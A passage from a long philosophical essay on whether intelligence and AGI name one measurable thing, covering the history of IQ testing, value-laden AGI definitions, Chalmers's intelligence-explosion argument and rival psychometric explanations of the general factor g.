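Gallie also required the parties to accept a shared example of the thing in dispute. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do in this case. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but Gopnik and LeCun don't accept that it is general. Still, Aguilera Briones's prediction doesn't depend on Gallie's full theory. If one person asks how much a system can do and another asks how quickly it learns, a new result may answer both questions without bringing them closer to agreement. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern so far, although a few years of disagreement can't show that a concept will always be contested. People might settle on a convention, as astronomers did when they voted on the definition of a planet.

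### What vagueness does to comparisons

A word can be vague or contested and still allow true comparisons. Nobody can name the exact height at which a man becomes tall, but a man of 190 centimetres is taller than one of 170. People who disagree about what democracy is can agree that Norway is more democratic than North Korea.

Height is an easy case because it has only one dimension. With intelligence, people also disagree about which abilities to count and how much weight to give each. If one system is at least as good as another at every ability on the list, and better at some, it ranks higher whatever positive weights we choose. If each is better at something, the ranking may depend on the weights. Suppose a program scores 90 out of 100 on written tasks and 40 on physical ones, and a person scores 60 on both. If the two kinds of task count equally, the program averages 65, which is higher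 than the person's 60. If physical tasks count double, the program's average falls to about 57, and the person ranks higher.

So it can be true that an adult is more intelligent than a toddler, and even that a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a frog, if the comparison leaves out abilities such as catching flies with the tongue. Whether a language model is more intelligent than a plumber may have no answer until someone specifies the tasks. This is a problem for anyone who expects AI to overtake people on a definite day. It is less of a problem for the claim that AI systems are becoming more capable, because a new model that beats its predecessor at nearly everything is ahead on almost any reasonable weighting of tasks.

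### The history of ranking people

Critics who stress values focus more on how people have used the idea of intelligence than on whether it has a common core. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) traces its political use back to Aristotle, who argued that some people are meant to rule because they have reason, and that those who lack it are slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans tended to value piety above cleverness and to justify kings' rule by descent or divine right. Aristotle's argument became popular again from the seventeenth century, when colonial powers wanted a justification for conquest and slavery.

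In the nineteenth century, researchers measured skulls to try to support the racial and social rankings they already believed in. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", argued in 1869 that mental ability was hereditary and determined people's success. He wanted to discourage the poor from having children. Cave points out that "intelligence" was not then a common word in English, and that it spread as part of the eugenics movement.

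The French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first modern test in 1905 with a more modest aim, to find children who needed special education. American psychologists turned it into a way of ranking everyone. Lewis Terman, who published a revision in 1916, predicted that future research would find "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. Carl Brigham used the results to rank "Nordic" people above other Europeans and black Americans, and his work contributed to stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

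This history doesn't show that intelligence tests measure nothing. Astronomers once tracked the planets partly to cast horoscopes, but that didn't make their records less accurate. The study of skulls failed because the measurements didn't support the rankings, and it would have failed whatever the researchers' motives. Cave concedes the same point, taking no position on the science of general intelligence, and he calls it "quixotic" to suggest abandoning the word.

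The history affects how much we should trust some of the evidence. Terman announced what proper racial comparisons would find before anyone had made them. If researchers would have reached the same conclusion whatever the data, their agreement is very weak evidence for it. Prejudice can also enter through the choice of questions. A tester who drops every question that girls answer better than boys will find that boys score higher, even if he scores the test correctly. These are reasons to examine a test, but we can't tell whether it is a bad one without examining it.

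Cave thinks the old associations still influence how people talk about AI. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that people in earlier centuries gave as much credit to hard work and virtue. He adds that Ian Deary, a leading intelligence researcher, lists creativity, wisdom and leadership among the things that intelligence tests don't measure. Hawking's claim is plausible only if "intelligence" covers every human talent. Someone who then uses test scores as evidence that machines will soon cure poverty has changed the meaning of the word partway through the argument.

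Cave also suggests that people fear superintelligent machines partly because their culture has taught them that the clever rule the less clever. That may well explain some of the fear, but it doesn't settle whether the fear is justified, since a machine could take control without having learned that idea.

### Values in definitions of AGI

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. For example, calling a soldier "brave" describes how he behaves in danger and also praises him for it. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is a thick concept, so anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having. They don't see this as a flaw, but they object that the people who write the definitions often present these decisions as technical ones.

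OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". It is unclear whether that includes unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children. The newsletter Notes from the Circus adds that economic value depends on what people want, and can change while the worker stays the same. A translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation forces her to lower her rates. OpenAI could reply that it wanted a definition that people can check, and that pay is a rough sign of what others find useful. Those are reasonable grounds for using the definition as a business target, but they don't make it a theory of intelligence.

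Definitions also differ on whether to include physical tasks. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" excludes physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that it doesn't explain why, although such tasks seem no harder to define than mental ones. They see the exclusion as a decision to value the mental over the physical.

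In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) questions whether thinking can be separated from physical ability. Many people who study biological intelligence doubt that its "cognitive" part could be put in a machine without a body, because human thought draws on physical and emotional experience. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is a physical task, but it also involves thinking, because you have to guess which cupboard holds the cups and notice if a jar is mislabelled.

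But we don't think a physicist is less intelligent because he is paralysed. He could still tell someone else how to make the coffee, and we could test whether an AI system knows how by letting it direct a person through an earpiece. This doesn't fully answer Mitchell, since the physicist may have learned about kitchens by using one. We would need experiments to find out whether a system can learn the same things from text and video, because leaving physical tasks out of a definition can't settle that.

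People who want to avoid these disputes can treat AGI as shorthand for performance on an agreed set of tasks, without claiming that the set captures what intelligence is. "Levels of AGI" starts out this way, to give researchers a common language for comparing models. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that choosing the tasks brings values back in, and they are right that someone has to choose. Aguilera Briones adds that a company's definition isn't false just because the company profits from it, though its financial interest is a reason to want outside checks.

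Once the list of tasks is public, however, whether a system can do them is a factual question. The choice of tasks matters less if the same systems come out ahead on every sensible list, because people with different values can then accept the same ranking. If the order changes whenever someone adds coffee-making or childcare, the ranking mostly reflects what the person who wrote the list chose to include.

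## The view that intelligence is a useful summary of correlated abilities

The more closely abilities are correlated, the less a ranking depends on who chose the tasks. If whoever is better at arithmetic is usually better at reading maps and solving riddles too, it hardly matters which of these we test. Scott Alexander builds his account of intelligence on this point in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*.

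### Bundles of useful correlations

Alexander thinks that concepts in general are "bundles of useful correlations". If he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he is claiming, among other things, that Tyson could lift heavier weights, beat her at wrestling and grip things more firmly. Each of these claims covers narrower ones, such as that Tyson's grip would be firmer on a particular test on a particular day. Nobody could list them all, since they include tests as unlikely as who would be quicker to lift an alligator while standing on one foot. We can say "stronger" instead because the claims will probably all be true or all be false.

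Alexander says we could fairly abandon the word "strength" if people with strong arms had no firmer grip than anyone else, and neither arm strength nor grip helped in a fight. But someone would be reifying strength if they insisted that Tyson was objectively stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, when each might beat the other at something.

He treats intelligence the same way. Einstein was better than a toddler at arithmetic, riddles, reading and figuring out how machines work, so he was more intelligent. But Einstein was better than Beethoven at physics and worse at composing, so there may be no answer to which of them was smarter.

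Alexander cites the SAT, an American university entrance test, as evidence that the abilities go together. Its verbal and maths scores have a correlation of 0.72, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The grip strengths of people's two hands have a correlation of 0.76. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick two test-takers at random, the one with the higher verbal score will also have the higher maths score about 76 per cent of the time. For grip strength, the equivalent figure is about 77 per cent. So exceptions are common among ordinary people, and become rare only when the overall gap is very large, as between Einstein and a toddler.

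The comparison is a little odd, because squeezing with the left hand and with the right are the same task. Grip strength and sprinting would be a better match for verbal and math ability. The two halves of the SAT are also alike in some ways, since both involve reading questions and answering them under time pressure. The figures show that strength and intelligence each include some closely related abilities, but not how wide a range of abilities either one covers.

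Alexander's example of Garry Kasparov, who scored 135 on an IQ test, shows both the strength and the limits of these correlations. Alexander thinks it is right to be surprised that the best chess player in the world scored no higher, and also that someone singled out only for his chess scored in about the top 1 per cent on a test of other abilities.

Alexander then extends the idea beyond people. Humans would do better than chimps or fish on both halves of the SAT, and GPT-4 does better than GPT-3 on both. He suggests a general principle that people, animals and artefacts that are better at one half are also better at the other. A pocket calculator is an obvious exception. Alexander allows for specialised animals, such as birds that navigate by instinct, and he could make the same allowance for calculators. But then the principle only covers systems that learn many kinds of task, and we would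 still have to find out which AI systems those are.

### The football quotient

One critic of Alexander's essay challenged its extension of general intelligence to machines by imagining a "football quotient", or FQ. A coach tests players on dribbling, shooting and other skills and adds up the scores. The total is a fairly good guide to who plays well, and might even help in choosing a basketball team. But it may not work for goalkeepers, and two players with the same FQ may have quite different skills. The critic thinks IQ is the same sort of useful but imperfect measure.

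Suppose the FQ has a written part about the rules and a physical part on the pitch. Among American adults, the two scores would probably be moderately correlated, because many people learn the rules by playing. The critic guessed that GPT-4 would score in the top 1 per cent on the written part, but GPT-4 couldn't take the physical part. A trained monkey might do passably on the physical part and fail the written one.

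The critic's explanation was that humans share an architecture, meaning the basic parts of a mind and how they connect. Nearly everyone has working vision, long-term memory, language and control of their limbs, so tests mostly measure differences in how well the same parts work. An AI system can lack some of these parts. GPT-4 might have passed a bar exam, but it had no lasting memory, so it couldn't have represented a client over several meetings. Voyager, a program that used a language model to play the video game Minecraft, learned to mine diamonds but couldn't build a house because its vision was so poor. The critic granted that "intelligence" is useful for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4, but considered "Is GPT-3 smarter than a self-driving car?" a bad question.

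The 0.72 correlation among people may not hold for minds in general, because people share roughly the same cognitive architecture and engineers can build AI with a different one.

A commenter on the reply agreed that AI systems have no general factor "besides raw amount of computation", which he thought was a huge exception, but he disagreed about why people have one. He pointed out that all the regions of one person's brain use much the same design of neuron, which differs slightly between people. Someone with better neurons would do a little better at everything, which might explain why general ability is correlated even with reaction speed and shooting accuracy. The amount of computation, and the efficiency of the software that uses it, could similarly affect everything a model does.

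If he is right, computation would explain test scores better than a general factor calculated from those scores. We can measure how much computation a developer used without testing the model, so it isn't circular to say that the model scored well because it had more. But computation can only link abilities that a system has some way of learning. A chess program that only ever sees chess positions won't learn to summarise a contract, however much computation it has.

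### What has happened since 2023

The commenter also said the critic's view had been sensible five years earlier, but that recent progress had come from larger models and more data, not from adding a new part for each kind of task. He predicted that once models could handle images as well as text, it wouldn't take much effort to have them program football-playing robots and do "pretty well" on the FQ.

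GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 give each side some support. As the commenter would expect, a general-purpose model learned to play games that are very different from a written exam. But Astra did far better when it could keep its own reasoning between moves, even though the network stayed the same size. This supports the critic, who had named memory as one of the parts that a model may lack.

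Robots are a harder test. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, a version of its Gemini 2.0 model that controls robots directly and can fold paper or pack a lunch box. This suggests that a model trained largely on text and images is a useful starting point for physical skills. But Google DeepMind also had to train it on data from robots, and packing a lunch box requires much slower movements than football. The commenter was probably right that the same model could take on more kinds of task, but "not much effort" looks optimistic.

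The critic described GPT-4 accurately, but the gaps in its abilities now look less permanent. Developers have added vision, memory and movement to models that began with text. That makes leading models easier to compare with one another, but not with the self-driving car.

### What holds the bundle together

Alexander's bundles resemble the loose clusters of properties that some philosophers count as natural kinds. The philosopher Richard Boyd developed this account in answer to Ian Hacking, who asked why, if a kind has fuzzy boundaries, we shouldn't say that people, rather than nature, group its members together. Onishi and Serpico explain that Boyd's answer was a "homeostatic mechanism", a causal process that keeps the properties together. This process determines which properties are linked, though people may choose the word for the kind.

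On this account, to decide whether intelligence is a natural kind, we need to know what causes the correlations between abilities, not just that they exist. For people, Alexander cites the biology of the brain as well as shared causes such as schooling and nutrition. For animals, he stresses the number of neurons and the length of childhood, and for AI, he points to the network's size, its arrangement and the amount of training data.

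Brains and computers both learn by adjusting connections between simple units, but brains do it with living cells and computers do it with arithmetic, so it is unclear whether they share the same mechanism. The philosopher Carl Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that human convention always plays some part in deciding which mechanisms define a kind. Even someone who accepts Boyd's account may therefore have to choose how closely two mechanisms must match, and that choice affects whether people and language models belong to the same kind.

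Some philosophers think Boyd asked for too much and a cluster only needs to be stable. Someone choosing students for a course could accept this, because she only needs the correlation between verbal and maths scores to be the same next year. Anyone forecasting AI has more reason to care about the mechanism, since it helps show whether the abilities will still go together after engineers change the design.

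Treating intelligence as one of Boyd's kinds raises a further difficulty. Serpico points out that geneticists treat general intelligence as a single trait that everyone has to some degree, like height, and not as a cluster. A psychiatrist can ask whether depression is a natural kind because it is a set of symptoms that some people have and others don't. The question makes less sense for low mood, which is one of those symptoms and comes in degrees. Someone who wants to use Boyd's account might do better to ask whether "systems that learn many kinds of task" form a kind, and to treat how well they learn as a separate question.

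### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a less demanding test of whether something is real. He was asking about beliefs, but his answer also applies to summaries of ability. He imagines a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. We can always describe it by giving the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots are random, there is no shorter way. But if each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white, with a few misprints, we can describe the rule and list the exceptions in far fewer bits. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of this sort is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

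A thousand people taking 20 tests produce 20,000 scores. If the tests are unrelated, we may have to write down every score, but if the scores are correlated, we can record one number for each person and a set of mostly small corrections, which takes less space. A single number for intelligence describes a real pattern to the extent that it shortens the record in this way.

Not every exact number is a useful summary. Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that contains all the socks he has ever lost. It has a definite location but is no use to anyone. We can likewise calculate an exact average of a computer's chess rating, weight and year of manufacture, but knowing it won't help us predict anything else.

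Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. In one of Dennett's examples, Jones uses a simple rule that is often wrong, while Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong less often. Both can get rich by betting on their patterns if they allow for errors. Astrologers' patterns fail this test, because people have only ever made money by selling them. Like Jones, an employer with 5,000 applicants might prefer something simple, such as one score for each, while a teacher with a single struggling pupil will want separate scores for reading, memory and arithmetic. Neither has to be wrong about what is there.

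People who hold this view can agree with Platonists that the pattern existed before anybody named it, since a chimpanzee would outdo a frog at a wide range of tasks even if no human had ever lived. They would also agree with nominalists that our purposes influence which tasks we count and how much error we tolerate. But they don't think there must be a hidden fact about whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven, and they would deny that intelligence is "only a label", because the word lets us predict things we haven't yet tested.

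This view is a modest kind of realism. Dennett shows, using rows of black bars he made in both ways, that a neat pattern can come from a neat process with errors added or from many small events that happen to produce the same look. So one number could summarise test scores well even if no single thing in the brain, or in a network, is responsible for them.

### An explosion without a single scale

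Alexander illustrates an intelligence explosion by imagining steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Only a very strong person can open it, but whoever does can take the steroids and become stronger still, in a "strength explosion". He thinks intelligence has already increased in this way. People became clever enough to invent writing, which let them pass on what they knew, and later to add iodine to their diet, which prevented goitre and raised IQ scores slightly. An AI system that was better than people at designing computer chips could help build a larger AI system sooner.

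Alexander says this shows only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen, and his examples support no more than that. One box of steroids makes a person stronger once. An explosion would require a series of boxes with tighter and tighter lids, each containing enough steroids to let someone open the next. Iodine doesn't work like that, because people who already get enough gain nothing from more.

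In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) worked out what an intelligence explosion would require, without assuming that there is such a thing as intelligence. He uses two abilities, G and H. G, which might be skill at programming, has to be self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. H is anything else we care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. Large enough increases in G must bring increases in H.

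More exactly, let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can give to something it creates. Chalmers requires that our own G′ is higher than our own G, and that for any two systems a and b in the series that follows, if a has more G than b, then

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Suppose people have a programming skill of 100 and can build a system with a skill of 110. That system is 1.1 times as skilled as we are, so the best system it can build must be at least 1.1 times as skilled as the best we can build, which means a skill of at least 121. If each system builds the best successor it can, skill will be more than a hundred times the human level after 49 generations. Other abilities correlated with programming skill can grow much more slowly. Chalmers only requires that, for any level of such an ability, some level of programming skill guarantees it.

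The argument fails if the returns shrink. If a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, skill never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it began. A commenter on Alexander's essay who had worked in drug development remembered new drugs becoming harder to find even as the techniques for finding them improved. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but suspects that a 10 per cent gain in abilities like these would lead to a larger gain next time. The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admits that if it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, such as a logarithmic one.

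G might also explode without other abilities improving. Programs could become superb at writing programs but no better at making peace or running a hospital. Chalmers calls it an open question how closely such abilities would be correlated, and warns, as the football critic later did, that a correlation among humans may not hold among machines. But he notes that the correlation only has to hold within one type of system. The original program also doesn't need every ability itself, because a system that has never played football could still design a robot that plays well.

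The commenter who compared computation to a general factor thought that replacing a single scale with a bundle of abilities makes the argument only "slightly weaker". That seems right if the bundle includes skill at designing AI and this skill leads to most of the others. If the skill doesn't lead to the others, we might get an explosion in programming ability and little else.

### Whether a summary can be a cause

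Is it reification to say that more intelligence would produce still more intelligence? We saw that a coach can't use a high strength score to explain a firm grip if he calculated the score from the grip. Alexander recalls a similar complaint about AI from the 2000s and 2010s, when researchers talked as if believing in intelligence were like believing that a car is made of horsepower and that nobody had to worry about the pistons.

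But it is reasonable to believe in horsepower. If two cars weigh the same, the one with more horsepower will usually climb a hill faster, whatever kind of engine it has. An engineer can only increase horsepower by changing the engine, but horsepower still affects how fast the car climbs.

Dennett defends causal claims of this sort with the example of a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York could read it. Its meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour or lettering does. He thinks if we can change something and reliably get a different result, we have found a cause, even if a physicist would describe the same events without mentioning meaning.

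A summary may fail this test when several different things can change it. Total cholesterol, for example, includes both LDL, which doctors associate with a higher risk of heart disease, and HDL, which they associate with a lower one. If we know only that a patient's total has gone up, we can't tell whether to worry. Similarly, a developer could raise a model's average score by teaching it more history or by making it better at programming. The average might rise by the same amount either way, but only the improvement in programming would help much in building the next model.

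So "more intelligence produces more intelligence" can be a reasonable shorthand if the usual ways of improving AI systems also make them better at AI research. More computation might do this, since it seems to improve many abilities at once, but training on a single subject might not. In Alexander's example, a firm grip opens the box of steroids, which then strengthen every muscle. We can call both "strength," but to predict whether someone will get the lid off, we should measure her grip. Similarly, to predict an intelligence explosion, we should pay more attention to how well a model can design another model than to its average score across many subjects.

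## Does the general factor in human test scores show one underlying thing?

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether the number that best summarises people's scores on mental tests stands for one thing in the mind. The argument began when Charles Spearman reported in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) that children who did well in one school subject usually did well in the others.

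Later researchers tested vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and mental rotation (imagining how a shape would look when turned). The scores nearly always correlated positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. We might instead have expected people with large vocabularies to be worse at rotating shapes, since people who spend their evenings reading have less time to build model aeroplanes.

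Spearman proposed that each mark depends on a general factor, which helps with every subject, and a specific factor, which helps with only one. Some subjects depend on the general factor more than others. In his data, classics depended on it more than telling apart notes of similar pitch did. If he was right, among children with the same amount of the general factor, those who are better at French should be no better at maths. His original data roughly fitted this prediction.

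### How to calculate a general factor

Suppose a thousand people take five tests, and the correlation between any two of the tests is 0.6. We rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is 1. The five tests then have a total variance of 5. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the five scores that accounts for as much of this variance as possible. Because all the correlations are equal, the weights are equal too, and the component ranks people in the same order as their average rescaled score.

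To find how much variance it accounts for, we can take any one test and add up its correlations with all five, including its correlation of 1 with itself:

1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4

Dividing by the total of 5 gives 68 per cent. If the tests were unrelated, the figure would be 1/5, or 20 per cent. In real data the correlations differ, so a computer has to find the best weights.

Factor analysis, which Spearman invented, is slightly different. It assumes that each score comes partly from something the tests share and partly from something unique to that test, and it tries to account only for the shared part. A test's correlation with a factor is called its loading. If there is one general factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In our example each loading must be √0.6, or about 0.77, and the factor accounts for 60 per cent of the variance. Kovacs and Conway say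 the figure is usually 40 or 50 per cent for real and varied tests. Psychologists call this factor g. They can estimate each person's position on it, but that doesn't show whether a ten-point gap means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

These percentages are weak evidence for one underlying thing, because the calculation always produces a general factor when all the correlations are positive, whatever caused them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi showed in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that this factor will usually account for much of the variance too. He had a computer generate a thousand random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and on average a single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance. Finding g in a set of test scores therefore tells us little more than that the scores are positively correlated, which is the fact that needs explaining.

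### Thurstone's separate abilities

Spearman's simple theory failed when psychologists tried larger and more varied sets of tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for instance, correlate more closely than the general factor can explain. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people instead have several independent "primary mental abilities". His theory also failed, because the abilities turned out to be correlated. Most psychologists settled on a compromise, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broader ones above them and the general factor at the top.

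The same test data can be described with or without a general factor. For example, suppose there are two verbal tests and two spatial tests, with a correlation of 0.7 between tests of the same type and 0.4 between tests of different types. We can describe this with a general factor that accounts for 40 per cent of the variance in every test, plus a verbal factor and a spatial factor that each account for another 30 per cent in their own tests. Or we can leave out the general factor and say that verbal ability accounts for 70 per cent of the variance in the verbal tests, spatial ability does the same for the spatial tests, and the two abilities have a correlation of about 0.57. Both descriptions reproduce the correlations between the tests exactly.

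Stephen Jay Gould based much of his charge of reification, or mistaking an abstraction for a real thing, on choices like this. He argued that if a psychologist can make the general factor disappear by describing the same scores differently, it isn't a thing in the head. He was right that the mathematics doesn't force us to believe in a general factor. But in our example, verbal and spatial ability still correlate at 0.57 when the description has no general factor, and we still have to explain why people who are good with words are usually good with shapes.

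### Thomson's dice

One answer is that different tests draw on some of the same small abilities. Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that this overlap would be enough to make test scores look as if they shared a general factor. He invented ten tests and used throws of 145 dice to score each imaginary boy who took them. Of these, 109 dice counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 each counted towards two to five. Thomson and his students threw the dice for 36 boys, and the correlations between the tests passed Spearman's check for a general factor, even though no die counted towards all ten tests.

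The same idea can reproduce our table of five tests. Imagine that the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, such as facts, habits and small skills. Each test draws on 600 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of her strengths in those 600. About 60 per cent of the elements in one test, or 360, will also be in any other test. If all the elements vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the two tests is

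360 / 600 = 0.6

A psychologist who analysed these scores would find a first component that accounts for 68 per cent of the variance, as before, but no single thing produces it. Only about 78 elements are likely to be in all five tests, and they make up 13 per cent of the elements in each test.

Thomson had shown only that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish a general factor from overlapping smaller ones, and he warned readers not to conclude that general ability is "a fiction". He later came to believe that his own model of overlapping factors was the more likely explanation.

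Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies that Thomson assumed the general ability he was trying to do without. Tredoux argues that an element that could help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson had only divided g into small parts. The arithmetic gives this some support. The sum of a person's 1,000 elements has a correlation of about 0.77 with each test, the same as the loading from factor analysis. So the general factor in Thomson's model is real in one sense, as a measure of that sum. But two people with the same total may be strong in quite different elements, and a low total has no single cause that a doctor could treat. Thomson wrote in 1950 that he would not object to factors if people thought of them as something like a cost-of-living index.

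The model also explains some facts badly. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, lists three that Jensen and another psychologist, Hans Eysenck, raised against it. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, though we would expect them to use few elements. Repeating a list of digits forwards and backwards seems to need much the same skills, but the two scores are only modestly correlated. And brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, though damage to widely shared elements should slightly impair every ability.

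Shalizi ran a version of Thomson's model with 2,766 independent abilities and 11 tests, and one factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance. He didn't offer the model as a serious account of thinking, and he noted that it works too well, because its invented scores pass a statistical test for having only one factor that scores from real intelligence tests fail. A LessWrong post also called *g, a Statistical Myth* fairly objects that the argument would be more convincing with a believable mechanism that fits the data and has nothing like g in it. Two more recent theories are attempts at such a mechanism.

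### Abilities that help one another grow

According to the theory of mutualism, abilities are correlated because they help one another develop. Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. If ecologists found that lakes with clearer water also had more fish and more kinds of plants, they might look for one hidden cause of lake quality, but they would also consider whether clear water helps the plants and the plants help the fish. Similarly, a child with a better memory may find it easier to learn good strategies for solving problems, and those strategies let her make better use of her memory.

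The equation for it comes from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a child's level in one mental process, such as short-term memory, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast that level is changing. The number aᵢ sets the speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit the process would reach without help. Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps process i, and the sum covers all the other processes. Growth stops when a process reaches its own limit plus the help it gets from the others.

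Van der Maas and colleagues simulated a thousand people with 16 processes each. They drew the limits independently, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely to have a high limit for language. When the processes didn't help one another, adult scores were uncorrelated. When each process helped every other with a strength of M = 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the scores well. A second simulation, with correlated limits and no help between processes, produced almost the same table of correlations. We therefore can't tell from adult test scores on a single occasion which explanation is right.

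The typical limit in the simulation was 3, and the equation implies that each process settles at about 12 with help from the other 15. Raising the limit of one process by 1 raises its final level by about 1.14 and that of each of the others by about 0.19. So one person might do well at everything because she began with an unusually good memory, and another because he had a gift for language, without there being any single quantity that both had more of from birth.

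If mutualism is right, correlations between abilities should be weak in babies and grow stronger as children develop, and early scores should predict later ones poorly. A 1949 study did find essentially no correlation between people's scores in their first three years and their scores at 18. But van der Maas and colleagues found that early scores also predict later ones poorly in their simulation with a general factor. In that simulation, the correlations between abilities only grow stronger, while under mutualism they can also weaken later on. Studies of children have variously found that these correlations strengthen, weaken or stay the same. The mutualism model can produce more than one of these patterns with different values of M, which makes it hard to refute.

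### Shared demands on attention

Kovacs and Conway's theory is closer to Thomson's. They think most tests draw on a few general "executive" processes, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind while using it, and on processes for particular kinds of material. When someone does a sum in her head or works out how puzzle pieces fit together, she has to ignore distractions and remember what she has already done. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain how this process overlap theory accounts for both main features of test scores. All the scores are positively correlated because the tests share the general processes, and tests of similar material form clusters because they also share the processes for that material.

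If this is right, the more a test demands of attention and working memory, the better it should predict other abilities. Practice might also weaken the correlations. Once people can do a task without thinking, their scores on it should be less closely related to their scores on other tasks. The existence of a general factor wouldn't by itself lead us to expect this, because it depends on which processes the task requires.

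On this theory, IQ is an index of several abilities rather than a reflection of one general ability (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). Kovacs and Conway argue that the correlations justify saying that someone with a better vocabulary than most people is probably also better than most at rotating shapes, but not that the person uses one ability, general intelligence, for both. Some brain injuries ruin spatial skills and leave vocabulary intact, and others do the reverse, which could hardly happen if both relied on the same ability.

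The effects of brain damage are therefore hard to reconcile with either Thomson's evenly spread elements or a single faculty that people use on every test. They are much easier to reconcile with the view of Jensen, who denied that g was a mental process at all. He thought it came from some property that affects every part of the brain, such as the speed of mental operations, in the way that low voltage dims every lamp in a house. Damage to one part of the brain could leave that property unchanged, just as a broken bulb leaves the voltage unchanged. But researchers haven't found the property. Kovacs and Conway consider the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that link its regions, a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in the general factor.

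Process overlap theory might also turn out to be g theory under another name. If controlling attention proved to be one ability that people use on nearly every test, g theorists could say that this ability is what they meant by g. One of them published a reply titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). The difference between the two theories matters most if there are several executive processes and people can be strong in one and weak in another.

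### Other tests, jobs and pigeons

Some researchers consider the whole dispute settled. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* calls the existence of g "presently largely undisputed". Whether that is true depends on what g means. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which applies the same methods to AI systems, Krakauer (2026) separates psychometric g, a statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the regularity. Thomson, van der Maas and Kovacs all accept the regularity. Supporters of g have three main arguments that it is more than a regularity.

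Different sets of tests give nearly the same general factor, or g. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared general factors from separate test batteries and found correlations above 0.95. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* adds the condition that each battery must cover a wide enough range of abilities. This is good evidence against the view that g merely reflects which tests a psychologist chose.

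However, Thomson's model predicts the same agreement. If two batteries had 15 tests each, and every test drew on 600 of the same 1,000 elements, the correlation between people's total scores on the two batteries would be 135/141, or about 0.96, because each battery would sample nearly all of the elements many times. Real batteries may also agree partly because of how psychologists design them. Shalizi suspects that nobody would now accept a new intelligence test unless its scores were correlated with those from established tests. But he grants that almost any set of mental tests will produce positive correlations, so this selection can't be the whole explanation.

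Supporters also point out that g predicts how well people do in education and at work, and how healthy they are. That counts against the view that "intelligence" is only a label, but it doesn't show that g has a single cause. Shalizi gives the example of a score that combines IQ, physical fitness and good looks. It would probably predict success in life better than IQ alone, but nobody would conclude that the three traits come from one underlying quality.

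The third argument comes from animals. Krakauer cites evidence of a general factor in mice, and Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the question across many species in 2017. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports something similar. Animals have no schools or exams, and psychologists can't have chosen their tasks by checking them against an IQ test. So if these results are reliable, human education and culture can't be the only reasons why abilities correlate. But a pigeon's abilities might overlap or help one another develop, just as ours might. Hunger or fearlessness, rather than intelligence, may also make some birds better at every task that offers food.

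### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The rival theories can produce the same table of correlations, so more tables of the same kind won't settle which theory is right. Changing one ability and measuring the others would be more useful. If a general factor causes the correlations, teaching children more words should improve their vocabulary scores but do little for their reasoning. If mutualism is right, their reasoning should also improve somewhat, provided the teaching happens while their minds are still developing. In the simulation, each of the other processes gained about a sixth as much as the one that improved directly, so a small experiment might miss the effect.

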